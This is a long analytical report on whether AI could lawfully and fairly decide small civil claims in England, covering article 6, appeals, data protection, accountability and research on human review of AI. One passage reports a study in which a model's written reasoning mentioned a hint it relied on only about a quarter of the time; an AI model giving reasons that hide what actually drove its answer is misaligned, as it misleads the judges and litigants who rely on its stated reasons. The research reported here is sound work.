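Strasbourg has said that it will not be so flexible with ordinary courts. In De Cubber v Belgium (1984), one of the trial judges had earlier investigated the defendant. The government argued that the appeal had cured any unfairness. Strasbourg disagreed, saying that the allowance it had made for professional bodies did not extend to first-instance courts. An appeal court could cure the unfairness by setting the decision aside, but the existence of an appeal was not enough. That was a criminal case, and Strasbourg may allow more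 latitude in a dispute over £900. Still, the ruling is a serious obstacle, and nothing in Hilborne's report suggests that Lord Sales dealt with it.

The appeal would disappoint the tenant. She would normally have 21 days to ask for permission to appeal, which she would get only if her appeal had a real prospect of success or there was some other compelling reason to hear it. If a judge refused without a hearing, she could usually ask for a short one. That would be her first chance to speak to a human, but the hearing would cover only whether her appeal was arguable, so she couldn't argue her case about the carpet.

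If the tenant got permission to appeal, a circuit judge would normally review the AI's decision without hearing witnesses or new evidence. Appeal judges are especially reluctant to overturn a finding about who was telling the truth, mainly because the trial judge saw the witnesses and they did not. That reason would not apply if an AI had only read two statements, so an appeal court might examine its findings more closely. The rules also let the court hold a full rehearing when justice requires one, but the tenant could not insist on a rehearing.

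So under the present appeal rules this version probably fails, unless Vos is wrong and the AI is itself a proper tribunal. No independent human would have had to decide whether she or the landlord was telling the truth. In Durham, Vos predicted that if people kept an appeal to a human judge, many would ask why machines shouldn't make the routine decisions and leave the judge as "the decision-maker of last resort". The answer depends on the kind of appeal, because a right to ask a judge for permission to argue that the AI was wrong is much weaker than a right to have a judge decide.

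The government could fix this by giving whoever lost an automatic right to a fresh hearing before a judge. The European Court of Human Rights accepted something similar in Öztürk v Germany (1984), a case about a motorist's fine. It said that officials could deal with minor offences so long as the person could take the decision to a tribunal that complied with article 6. On that basis, the AI's ruling would be binding only if neither side rejected it in time. If the tenant rejected it, a judge would hear the case from the start. If she had clear notice and a reasonable deadline but did nothing, she would have had access to a court and chosen not to use it.

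This is the safest way to use AI without consent, but it also saves the least money. Every disappointed party would have a reason to ask for a judge, particularly a landlord who gains from delay. Ministers would be tempted to add a fee, or to charge costs to anyone who did no better at the hearing. A modest charge might be lawful, but one that deterred a tenant with a good case would in practice leave her with only the AI's decision.

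Parliament could pass an Act that gave her no such right, and British judges couldn't strike it down. They would first try to interpret it compatibly with article 6. If they couldn't, the higher courts could only declare it incompatible, which would leave the AI's ruling in place. She would then have to take the United Kingdom to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg over £900.

### Data protection law and the EU's AI Act

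When Vos discussed automated decisions in Edinburgh, he quoted article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. That article is the source of the British restriction that Parliament loosened in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, which took effect in February 2026, require an organisation to tell a person about a solely automated decision and let her comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. A decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so the rules would still apply if an official simply clicked "approve".

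The restrictions are tighter for sensitive data such as health records. If the tenant explained that she had been too ill to clean the flat, the AI could use that information only with her explicit consent, or where the law authorised the decision and there was a substantial public interest in it. These rules could affect welfare cases much more than deposit disputes, because claims for disability benefits consist largely of health data.

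Courts acting in their judicial capacity are exempt from several data protection rights, such as people's right to obtain copies of their data. The exemption doesn't appear to cover the rules on automated decisions, so those would probably still apply to an AI in the county court. But the data protection regulator can't supervise courts acting judicially, so the tenant would have to rely on the courts to enforce the rules against themselves. The "human intervention" would not necessarily have to come from a judge either. Intervention by a trained court officer might satisfy data protection law but still fall well short of what article 6 requires.

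The EU's AI Act classes as high-risk any AI system that helps a judicial authority to research and interpret the facts and the law, or to apply the law to those facts. Systems used in a similar way in out-of-court dispute resolution also count, but those that only do administrative work, such as anonymising judgments, do not. Under article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Vos noted in Sydney that this requirement does not stop machines from advising judges.

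It is less clear whether the EU AI Act stops AI systems from replacing judges. Its definition of high-risk systems covers those that "assist" a judicial authority. In Durham, Vos said that this might cover only advice, but that it would be surprising if it left out the decisions themselves. Under the Act's preamble, AI may support judges but the final decision must remain a human activity. However, a preamble guides interpretation and does not itself create a ban, and the Act's list of prohibited uses does not include AI judges.

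The Act came into force in August 2024, and its high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone them for this category until 2 December 2027. The Act doesn't bind the county court, because the United Kingdom has left the EU. But Hogan Lovells' lawyers warn that disputes involving people or businesses in the EU could bring a system within the Act's rules even when the case is in Britain. A company that sold the same AI adjudicator to landlords in London and Dublin would have to design it to meet the stricter of the two countries' rules.

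## Who answers for an AI decision, and can a human still check it?

People who lose a case in England know which judge decided it and can find out why. Judges must give reasons, although in a small claim the judge may just speak for a few minutes at the end of the hearing, and nobody publishes what was said. Losers can ask for permission to appeal if they think the reasons are wrong, and can complain to the Judicial Conduct Investigations Office if they think the judge behaved badly, for instance by bullying a witness or taking a year to give judgment. The Lord Chancellor and the Lady Chief Justice can then reprimand the judge or, in serious cases, dismiss one who sits below the High Court.

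However, the complaints office does not consider whether a decision was right, and nobody can sue a judge for an honest mistake. Judges answer for their mistakes mainly by explaining their decisions, under their own names, to a higher court that may publicly say they were wrong.

Judges are also responsible for whatever AI contributes to their work. Birss told a conference of expert witnesses in June 2025 that judges "take full personal responsibility for what goes out in their name", according to Lee's *Seven key insights* (2025). He called AI "a poor and unsafe tool" for answering a question if you couldn't recognise the right answer. His rule therefore works only while judges know enough law to notice when the AI is wrong.

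### The Evans ruling

Judge McNall's tax ruling of August 2025 shows how this responsibility works in an AI-assisted decision. It appears to be the first published UK decision made with AI assistance, according to Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling*. The taxpayers in eleven appeals, with about £15 million at stake, wanted HMRC to disclose more documents about their offshore trusts.

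McNall (2025), in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC*, wrote that he had treated the AI's summaries of the documents as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use AI for legal research. Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* notes that the judiciary's guidance warns against that use. He said judges don't generally have to describe their preparatory work, but he thought it right to do so in this case.

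He also quoted the test that an appeal tribunal had recently set in the Medpro case, which is that a fair reading of the decision must show that the judge used "their own independent judgment". His ruling passes that test fairly easily. He doubted HMRC's search partly because the taxpayers held eight documents from 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list. He rejected HMRC's complaint that the taxpayers were on a "fishing expedition", but refused to make HMRC hand over its internal papers or its correspondence with foreign tax authorities. Anyone who disagrees can point to the step they think is wrong, and both sides had 56 days to ask for permission to appeal.

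It was easy to use AI responsibly in this case. The arguments filled five written submissions, so McNall could check the summaries by reading the originals. Both sides had barristers, who would have noticed if he had misdescribed their arguments. Legal Futures reported that he is a part-time judge who practises as a tax barrister, so he also knew the field.

A county court judge with a very long file and two parties without lawyers would have none of these advantages. Birss said in the same 2025 speech that people were nearly unable to handle the largest collections of documents without help. A judge who relies on a summary because the file is too long to read can still sign the ruling, but she takes responsibility for something she hasn't checked.

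Some judges have signed rulings without checking them properly. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings that contained made-up quotations and misstated the outcomes of cases, according to the R Street Institute's *Due Processing*. The litigants were able to spot the errors because the judges had given written reasons. The judges faced few formal consequences, although lawyers who make the same mistake face sanctions.

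### If no judge signs the ruling

If an AI in the county court decided against the tenant with the £900 deposit claim, she could still appeal, within whatever limits the law set. She would get written reasons, probably longer and clearer than a busy district judge would give, but nobody could guarantee that they showed how the AI had actually reached its decision. She would have less need for the complaints system, because an AI is unlikely to shout at her or take a year to give judgment.

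A tenant whose case was decided by an AI would lose a named person responsible for getting it right. A judge has a reason to be careful because a higher court may criticise the decision, whereas an AI has no career or reputation to protect. The tenant might not mind if the AI were more accurate than the judge, but no one would owe her an explanation when it made a mistake.

The judge who reviews the AI's decision is a partial substitute, because she can answer only for her own review. If the law lets her consider only points of law, she can't vouch for what the AI decided about the carpet. She also can't answer for cases that nobody brings to her.

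The court service is better placed to answer for the system as a whole. It would buy the software, test it and decide when to switch it off, so it could publish the error rate and explain it to Parliament. That matters a lot because a fault in the software could affect thousands of cases in the same way. But the service is an agency of the Ministry of Justice, and ministers should not defend the result of an individual case. A benefit claimant who lost to the government would have good reason to distrust the government's explanation.

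The supplier would know most about the model, but its contract would be with the government, not the tenant. The supplier would probably try to limit its liability and keep the details of its product secret. The government could insist on different terms, including compensation for people who lost their cases because of a fault in the software. The tenant would then have a remedy that she lacks against a human judge, though she would first have to prove that the software was at fault.

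Another option is to make one named judge responsible for the system. That judge would approve each version, read a sample of its rulings and publish the results, while other judges reviewed individual cases. The judiciary already has a lead judge for AI and a steering group, so this would extend an existing role. The arrangement would need judges who can tell a sound ruling from one that merely reads well, and Lord Sales doubts there will be enough of them.

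### Lord Sales on how lawyers learn

Lord Sales spent most of his reported speech on this problem. He said the dull work that firms give to junior lawyers is "part of the process by which lawyers learn", Hilborne reported. A junior reads 50 cases and starts to sense which ones matter. She drafts a note and a senior colleague criticises it. She goes through the other side's documents and learns how untidily facts emerge. She makes bad points and discovers why they are bad. If all goes well, "something called professional judgment develops".

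He said a firm that gives this work to AI may be more productive this year but fail to develop its own people for the next ten. He thought the judiciary had the same problem. If judges stop researching, analysing and writing because machines do it for them, their "critical faculties will atrophy". The courts could then require a human to check every AI-generated judgment while removing the training that teaches people how to check, which he said is "not a sustainable model".

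As a remedy, he suggested "protected parts of legal education and professional development" in which people have to research, draft and reason without AI. Firms might pick a smaller group of lawyers and invest much more in each, and the same might apply to training judges. The profession might need far fewer people, but this "expert cadre" would need more intensive training to question and control what AI produced. He admitted the result might be "economically uncomfortable".

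Lord Sales is probably right about how lawyers learn, but Hilborne does not report who Lord Sales thought should pay for the training. England recruits its judges from experienced lawyers, so the courts depend on training that law firms and barristers' chambers provide. A firm that spends ten years training someone to work without AI may lose her to a rival or to the judiciary, so it has little commercial reason to produce good judges for the state.

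A small group of highly trained people would also struggle to review a large number of cases. If AI decided 50,000 small claims a year and one loser in five asked for a judge, the courts would have 10,000 cases to review, nearly as many as the county court now tries in three months. The group could manage that many only by reviewing each case quickly or by turning most requests away.

This warning is also in some tension with his suggestion, later in the speech, that low-value civil disputes are a "possible field of experimentation". Many county court judges start by sitting part-time, and small claims are among the first cases they hear. If AI took those cases, new judges would lose much of the routine work in which they learn to weigh evidence. An experiment limited to a few hundred claims, or to parties who had agreed to it, would do little harm. A permanent scheme would need to reserve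 enough small claims for new judges to practise on.

### Vos and Susskind on what lawyers will be for

Vos had spoken about the same difficulty seven months earlier, so he was not answering Lord Sales. Vos (2026), in *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age*, told law teachers at Exeter on 16 April that it would be "hard to train lawyers in these analytical skills" once AI did the research and groundwork. He added, "I am sure we will find ways around that problem," but did not suggest any. He said students would still have to learn basic subjects such as contract, tort and criminal law, and he was having second thoughts about his earlier view that new technology would fundamentally change their courses.

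He said clients already bring lawyers answers from AI and ask whether they are correct, expecting to pay less for that, and that firms were recruiting fewer people as a result. In future, he said, lawyers would explain machine decisions to the people affected, who would need much longer to understand and accept a ruling than the machine took to make it. He could not imagine a time when human judges would give up the final say on the most difficult and consequential cases.

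These jobs all require the judgement that Lord Sales wants to protect. A lawyer can't check an AI's advice unless she can work out the answer herself, and a judge who hears only the hardest cases will have had no easier ones to learn from. Vos and Lord Sales agree about the problem, but Vos is much more confident that somebody will solve it.

Richard Susskind, a professor who has written about law and technology for 45 years, thinks the problem will largely disappear. In September 2026, two months before the report of Lord Sales's speech, he published an anniversary edition of his book *The Future of Law* with a new introduction. According to Rose (2026), in *Susskind*, he argued that lawyers who rely on human judgement to protect their jobs confuse a process with its outcome. He sees judgement as the way humans deal with uncertainty, and compares asking whether a machine has it to asking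 whether a submarine can swim. For him, the test is whether the machine can handle uncertainty. He says "the judgement objection falls away" because he thinks the machine plainly can, as it draws on far more data than any lawyer's experience.

He also expects most legal AI to need no supervision by the early 2030s. By then, he wrote, having a human in the loop "will more likely diminish than improve performance". If so, training a cadre of experts to correct AI would waste money, because their corrections would usually make the results worse.

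Susskind's argument is reasonable, but courts could not act on it without evidence that the AI was right more often than the people checking it. There are no known correct answers for disputed points of law or a witness's honesty, so researchers would have to compare the AI's rulings with the views of experienced judges. Courts would therefore need some well-trained humans to establish that AI could replace most of them. Susskind accepts that criminal law may be different, because society may regard human involvement as "intrinsically important". Sharp and Lord Reed would say the same of many civil cases.

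### Do people catch AI's mistakes?

The experiment closest to Lord Sales's concern dealt with default judgments for debt in California. The Superior Court of Los Angeles must check that each claim meets more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first examined 188 cases in which the court had given judgment for companies that buy debts. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of them because of serious defects in the claim, and should have reduced the amount in another 10%. The court's lawyers had an average of about four minutes to review a file of roughly 55 pages.

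The researchers then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. A random half saw recommendations from an AI assistant, which quoted the relevant passages and linked them to the original pages. The students with the assistant were 6% more accurate and about 26% faster on the average requirement. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without the assistant got right.

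These results give some support to both Lord Sales and Susskind. The AI alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements tested. Students using the AI did slightly better than the AI alone on six of the seven, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. So humans still seemed to add a little, even though they were students new to the job. But the assistant used GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer models easily outperform, and a better model would leave less for humans to correct. Both groups also missed serious errors. In 11 of the reviews the claim had a fatal defect, and the students with AI rejected nine of these while those without it rejected eight.

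Studies that deliberately give experts wrong advice have produced much worse results. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, published in 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced ones fell from 82% to 46%.

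That is decent evidence for an expert cadre, since the most experienced readers resisted bad advice more than twice as often as the beginners. Even they, though, were wrong more than half the time when the supposed AI misled them. The figures don't transfer directly to courts, because judges have longer to think than a radiologist with a stack of scans and usually hear from somebody who says the answer is wrong. But a judge who had approved hundreds of sound AI rulings might well be as trusting as the radiologists when a bad one came along.

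Another medical review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that people defer more to AI when its answer is harder to check, and that seeing the AI's explanation doesn't reliably help and can make them trust a wrong answer more. This is a serious worry for judges, because an AI judgment would come with a full set of plausible reasons. The Los Angeles assistant may have worked better because it sent users to the original documents.

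The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on data that an AI had already labelled. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. A judge might need only one line to agree with an AI ruling but would have to write a new judgment to disagree. Courts could reduce this imbalance by requiring judges to give their own reasons in both cases.

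Training can change how judges use AI, though the best evidence doesn't show whether it helps them catch errors. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) ran a field experiment with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. They gave 1,197 judges a legal chatbot called JudgeGPT and six evening lectures on using it. Another 180 got the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and 182 got only the general course. Courts with a typical share of judges trained to use the chatbot resolved about 6% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. The lectures also steered judges towards tasks such as improving a text and away from open-ended legal questions, where made-up answers are more likely and harder to check.

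Appeals are a poor measure of accuracy, because many people with a good case never appeal. The researchers also compared the quality of judgments before and after, but used GPT to do it. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked GPT's choices agreed with them 71% of the time, about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. The study is good evidence that AI can help judges get through more work, but much weaker evidence that the extra decisions were right. These judges had also learned their trade before they got the chatbot, so the results can't be used to answer Lord Sales's question about people who train with AI from the start.

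### Making human review work

Lord Sales's model has one clear advantage over a system in which a judge approves every AI ruling. His reviewing judge would see mainly the cases that somebody had challenged, and the loser would tell her what the AI had got wrong, which is help that none of the radiologists had. But this depends on losers challenging rulings, and in Los Angeles only 6% of defendants in debt cases even respond to the claim. So judges would also need to look at cases that nobody had challenged.

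When judges do review an AI's ruling, the experiments suggest that they should reach their own view before seeing it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists several studies in which judges were prone to anchoring, which means staying too close to the first figure or answer they see. A judge could leave the AI's ruling until the end of a fresh hearing, but not in an ordinary appeal, where the ruling is what the judge has to examine. A fresh hearing would therefore be the better protection, but it would take almost as much work as having a judge decide the case in the first place.

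Courts could also insert deliberate mistakes into the rulings that judges review, to keep them alert and to measure how many they miss. This idea has some support from a survey of 380 Indian law students in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026). Students who had repeatedly come across fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for those who never had. These are self-ratings, so the real difference may be smaller, but it makes sense that people check more carefully after running into AI errors.

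A second AI could do some of the checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 extracts from legal documents and asked five models to find them. GPT-5 did best and found 84% of the errors, but its overall score suggests that more than half of its warnings were false alarms. Current models would probably do better. A person would still have to decide which warnings to believe, and a checker built on the same model as the AI judge might miss the same mistakes.

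Public opinion is unlikely to force courts to review AI decisions properly. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to assess sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought an algorithm's decisions were less fair than a human's. The gap disappeared overall when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the human barely looked at it. Among Black liberals, the gap only narrowed. The researchers warn of "human-washing", where token oversight can make a bad system look legitimate. A court that cut its reviews from an hour to four minutes might lose very little public trust, so it should have to publish how long its judges spend on each review and how often they overturn the AI.

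## Would AI decisions be fair and open to scrutiny?

An AI decision can be unfair in several ways. Suppose the stain on the tenant's carpet was already there when she moved in. If the AI rejects her £900 claim, its decision is inaccurate. If it rejects her claim but accepts a neighbour's on the same evidence, it is inconsistent. If most of its mistakes go against tenants, or against people who write poor English, it is biased.

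A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Robodebt, for example, was consistent but wrong. An AI could get 95% of deposit claims right and still be biased, if tenants should have won nearly all of the other 5%.

Accuracy is the hardest to measure. In *Artificial intelligence & justice*, an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, Sargeant (2026) warned that legal data rarely contains a "ground truth" to check decisions against. She added that researchers can struggle to tell bias against a group from valid legal reasoning. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by running experiments with invented cases, in which they can change one fact at a time.

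### GPT-4o and the war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. In an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, 31 US federal judges had decided the same appeal. It had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court had either followed precedent or departed from it. Legally, the defendant's character should have made no difference.

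Spamann and Klöhn found that the rates at which judges upheld convictions differed by 45 percentage points between the more and less sympathetic defendants, while precedent had no detectable effect. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as did students who took part in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the judges but failed, and concluded that "Judge AI is a formalist judge, not a human judge."

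The experiment shows what swayed each group, but not which group was right. Spamann and Klöhn deliberately used a weak precedent, so a good judge might have given it little weight. The 31 judges were split among four versions, so each version had only about eight. Nobody had to decide who was telling the truth, which is the main difficulty in the tenant's case.

In a second experiment, the pair asked GPT-5 which state's law applied to a claim about a car accident, a question that did have a correct answer. GPT-5 got it right every time. Federal judges who had faced the same question followed the law only about half the time, and some made mistakes even when they had a firm rule to apply instead of a flexible standard.

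OpenAI has since replaced both models with stronger ones, so these results probably understate how well AI can now answer a clear legal question. The results don't show whether newer models are equally strict, since that depends partly on how a company trains them.

AI did much worse in other tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave several models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. The examiners, who included members of the chamber, found "cardinal errors" and said of one model's work that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Those models are now at least a year old, so the marks are out of date. But AI that does well on American law may not do well on other countries' law, and Sargeant found that general-purpose models made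 more errors on UK law.

### Is a stricter judge a fairer one?

The Washington Post said the war crimes result revealed "either the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom", as quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*.

An unlikeable defendant has the same right to a lawful decision as a likeable one, and the law gives no reason to treat them differently. Decisions that strictly follow the law are also easier to predict, which helps people decide whether to sue or settle.

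But no one who writes a rule can foresee every case, so a judge sometimes has to notice that it has produced an absurd result. For example, a Universal Credit rule cut people's benefits because their employers paid them early. A strict AI might have applied that rule correctly to every claimant. The students' agreement with GPT-4o suggests that judges learn on the job to look beyond precedent, which could be wisdom or a bad habit.

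Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, concluded that AI should support human judges, not try to replicate them. In a later lecture Posner thought it unlikely to replace them anytime soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

How fairly an AI could decide a low-value claim depends largely on the kind of law involved. If a parking charge depends only on how long a car stayed, there is little reason to want a flexible judge. But in the deposit claim, even if the tenant marked the carpet, the landlord can't charge her for fair wear and tear. Fair wear and tear is a standard that depends on the carpet's age, its quality and who was living there. If an AI replaced that standard with a rule about the size of the stain, its decisions would be predictable but wrong.

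The human review Lord Sales suggested might not help with this problem. If the reviewing judge could consider only points of law, and the AI had applied a harsh rule correctly, there would be no mistake to correct. A fresh hearing would let the judge use whatever discretion the law allows.

### Which side would the AI favour?

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models with human participants on 25 questions about whether somebody's conduct was legally reasonable. The models' answers generally tracked the human ones but varied less. The models also occasionally turned a flexible standard into a fixed rule, and tended to be more favourable to governments and corporations.

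That last result raises a serious concern about Lord Sales's examples. A benefit claimant faces a government department, and many small claims are between a person and a company. A slight leaning towards the larger party would be almost impossible to spot in one ruling but could change the outcome of thousands of cases. But the study doesn't show that AI would be worse than the county court, because it did not compare the models with county court judges, who may have leanings of their own.

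A district judge who is hard on tenants affects only the people who come before her, and the judge in the next courtroom may be more generous. If every county court used the same model, all tenants would face the same bias, but the court service could correct it everywhere at once if somebody noticed it.

An AI might also be unfair to people who explain themselves badly. Sargeant analysed more than 3,800 queries that over 1,000 people sent to a legal tool based on GPT-4, and Jones reported that 70% of them gave no factual context. A district judge can ask a tenant when she first noticed a stain and whether she told anybody. An AI could ask such questions too, and in more languages. The court would still need to check that the AI asked the right questions, and that people who gave short answers didn't lose more often than they should.

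The opposite problem is a party whose case sounds better than it is. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to measure this, using models of differing ability as advocates and giving identical material to 20 models or set-ups acting as judges. A court could adapt the method by having someone rewrite a weak deposit claim well and a strong one badly, then checking whether the AI's decisions changed. Good advocates sway human judges too, but few people hire an advocate for a small claim. If landlords could afford a better chatbot than their tenants, an easily persuaded AI judge would give them an advantage they don't have now.

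### What would there be to watch?

Even a fair system has to let outsiders see that it is fair. The leading case on open justice is Scott v Scott (1913). Mrs Scott had her marriage annulled after a private hearing, then sent copies of the transcript to a few people, including her husband's father and sister, to protect her reputation. A judge held her in contempt of court, but the House of Lords overturned that ruling and said a court could not sit in private merely to spare people embarrassment. Anyone who wanted a private hearing had to show that justice could not be done otherwise. Lord Shaw quoted the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's view that publicity "keeps the judge himself while trying under trial".

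By the time of Cape v Dring (2019), judges did much of their work by reading documents, so someone watching in court could miss most of a case. A group that supports asbestos victims wanted the papers from a six-week trial involving Cape, a former asbestos manufacturer, after the case settled before judgment. The Supreme Court, whose panel included both Lord Briggs and Lord Sales, said the main purposes of open justice are to let the public hold judges to account and to help people understand how the courts work and why they decide as they do. People need to know the issues and the evidence to understand a decision, so a court can let outsiders see documents. They must explain why they want them, and the court weighs the benefit to open justice against any harm and the cost.

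A reporter at the tenant's hearing could watch the judge question the tenant and the landlord. If an AI decided the case from two written statements, there would be no hearing to watch, so any openness would have to come from documents, including the statements, the AI's instructions, a record of which version of the AI the court used, and the ruling. Cape v Dring helps somebody who wants the papers from one case. But a researcher who suspected that the AI was unfair to tenants would need thousands of files and could hardly apply for each one separately, so the court would have to publish them routinely.

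The courts aren't especially open now. Judges can decide a small claim without a hearing if both sides agree, and hardly anyone watches the hearings that do take place. Even in the Administrative Court, research cited by Sargeant found that only 55% of 5,408 judgments from 2015 to 2020 were on the free website BAILII. The rest were available only through a commercial subscription. An AI ruling would be in writing, so the court could publish an anonymised copy of every one at little cost, which would be an improvement on the current small claims track.

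Outsiders could also run the case again, changing the tenant's name, improving her spelling or making the landlord a company, to see whether she still lost. This is impossible with a human judge, who can't forget a case and decide it afresh. Being able to rerun cases is probably the best argument for AI decisions on grounds of openness, but it works only if the court keeps every version of the system and lets independent people test it.

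Publishing everything would also create problems. Statements in small claims can contain details about illness, debt or family trouble. A landlord who knew the AI's exact instructions might write his statement to exploit them. The court could keep some of this material from the public but would have no good reason to keep it from independent testers.

### Are the printed reasons the real ones?

Ebrahimi Afrouzi argued in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even an AI that perfectly predicted a good judge's decisions should not be a judge. Its answers would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, rather than from the kind of reasons a valid judgment needs. He thought no improvement in the technology could fix this. Like Sharp in his account of language models, Ebrahimi Afrouzi underrates what good prediction requires.

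There is better evidence for Sharp's narrower worry that a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones. A model writes its text one piece at a time, so reasons written before the result can influence it, but so can anything else in the file. For example, the landlord's confident tone might make a ruling for him more likely, and the AI might then write that his account was "more detailed". In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When the company's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may mention such influences more often, but a court would have to test that.

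Thorough reasons aren't a reliable sign of a correct decision either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), people scored 60 AI analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases. The analyses that correctly predicted the court's decision were hardly more comprehensive than those that got it wrong. The study was small, and comprehensive arguments aren't necessarily sound. Still, the tenant could not assume that the AI had decided her case correctly because its ruling was long and careful.

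The war crimes experiment supports the reply that human judges' reasons are no better than an AI's. The judges wrote about precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character. An appeal court reading those reasons could not have known that the defendant's character had influenced the decisions.

But judges also sometimes change their minds while drafting a judgment, because they find that the argument doesn't work. Having AI draft the reasons could remove that check. Sargeant describes a study of courts in Shenzhen, China, where the judge decides first, a language model drafts the reasoning and the judge revises it. The researchers warned of "echoes of bias", because the AI may find arguments for whatever the judge first thought. A court that keeps human judges but has AI draft their reasons could therefore end up with less reliable reasons than it has now.

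So it makes sense to judge an AI mainly by how it decides large numbers of cases, and to treat its explanations with some suspicion. But the tenant still needs written reasons, because she can't base an appeal on the system's average error rate.

### Who controls the software?

Independent testing is harder if a private company owns the system. On 10 November 2026, two weeks before the press report of Lord Sales's speech, Hilborne (2026), in *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"*, covered a report on private technology in the family courts. Its author was Natalie Byrom, a former technology adviser to the court service, and the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory published it as *Delegated by default?*

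Byrom said the government had once deliberately chosen technology that the public sector built and owned, but was now increasingly leaving digital and AI services to private companies. It had done so largely without planning to, because money was short, the court service's £1 billion digital reform programme had underperformed, and generative AI had arrived quickly. She called the existing protections "wholly inadequate".

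She also found a problem with the secure version of Microsoft's Copilot that family judges already use. Microsoft has advised against using Copilot "in ways that could affect an individual's legal status or rights". A judge who uses it to tidy her grammar is probably following that advice, but the courts would clearly be going against it if they used their present software to decide cases.

*Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) objects to judges even asking a chatbot what a word means, because private interests shape the models. Sharp's warning about judicial independence rests on a similar concern. The problem would be most obvious if a customer sued the company that supplied the AI judge.

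A supplier would probably also want to keep its model secret. In Scott v Scott, the Lords accepted that a court could sit in private to protect a secret manufacturing process, because a public hearing might destroy what the parties were arguing about. A software company might try to rely on that exception, but its case for secrecy would be much weaker, because the secret would be part of how the court reaches its decision rather than the subject of the dispute.

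Public ownership might help, but the reform programme that Byrom criticised shows that it doesn't guarantee good software. The courts could instead run an open model on their own computers. Sargeant notes that outsiders can inspect the inner workings and training data of open-source systems, but not those of the proprietary models that dominate in the UK. Inspecting a model won't reveal whether it is fair to tenants, so researchers would still have to test its decisions.

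The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, has been looking at the use of AI by lawyers, not judges, according to its terms of reference, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. In its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), the council said that nobody should have to declare help with things like transcription and spelling. By the end of October 2026, it had recommended that witness statements and expert reports include a declaration of any use of AI in preparing them, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reported that the council wanted a new practice direction, which is a set of detailed court rules.

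These proposals are sensible but oddly unbalanced. An expert would have to tell the court that he had used AI to help with his report, but the judge could use AI to summarise that report without telling him.

### What the courts have measured so far

Sargeant's review, published in July 2026, mapped 45 AI tools that UK justice bodies, advice services and companies were using or developing. Jones reported that only seven had any public evaluation data. The court service in England and Wales had seven tools, and only one had any form of evaluation. That evaluation was a 2020 report on software that helps lawyers sort documents, so it predates modern chatbots.

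Her central criticism was that evaluations focus on efficiency. She found no study of how AI-assisted processes had affected the people in the UK whose cases they sorted, advised on or decided. No evaluation of a working UK system had tested whether human oversight was effective, although official policy treats it as the main safeguard. This is a serious gap for Lord Sales's model, which depends on human review.

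Even the evidence on efficiency is weaker than it looks, because much of it comes from staff estimating their own time savings. When the Department for Business and Trade tested Copilot, staff reported saving more than an hour on each written document, but the evaluation found no evidence that these savings had made the department more productive. Hertfordshire police tried AI-generated witness statements and saved no time, because officers had to correct invented details and awkward storytelling.

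### What an AI pilot would have to publish

If the county court ran a pilot in which AI decided deposit claims with both sides' agreement, it should publish beforehand which claims qualify, who supplies the AI, which version is used and, as far as possible, what instructions the AI has. It should also say at the outset what results would end the pilot, because a court with a long backlog will be tempted to call anything fast a success.

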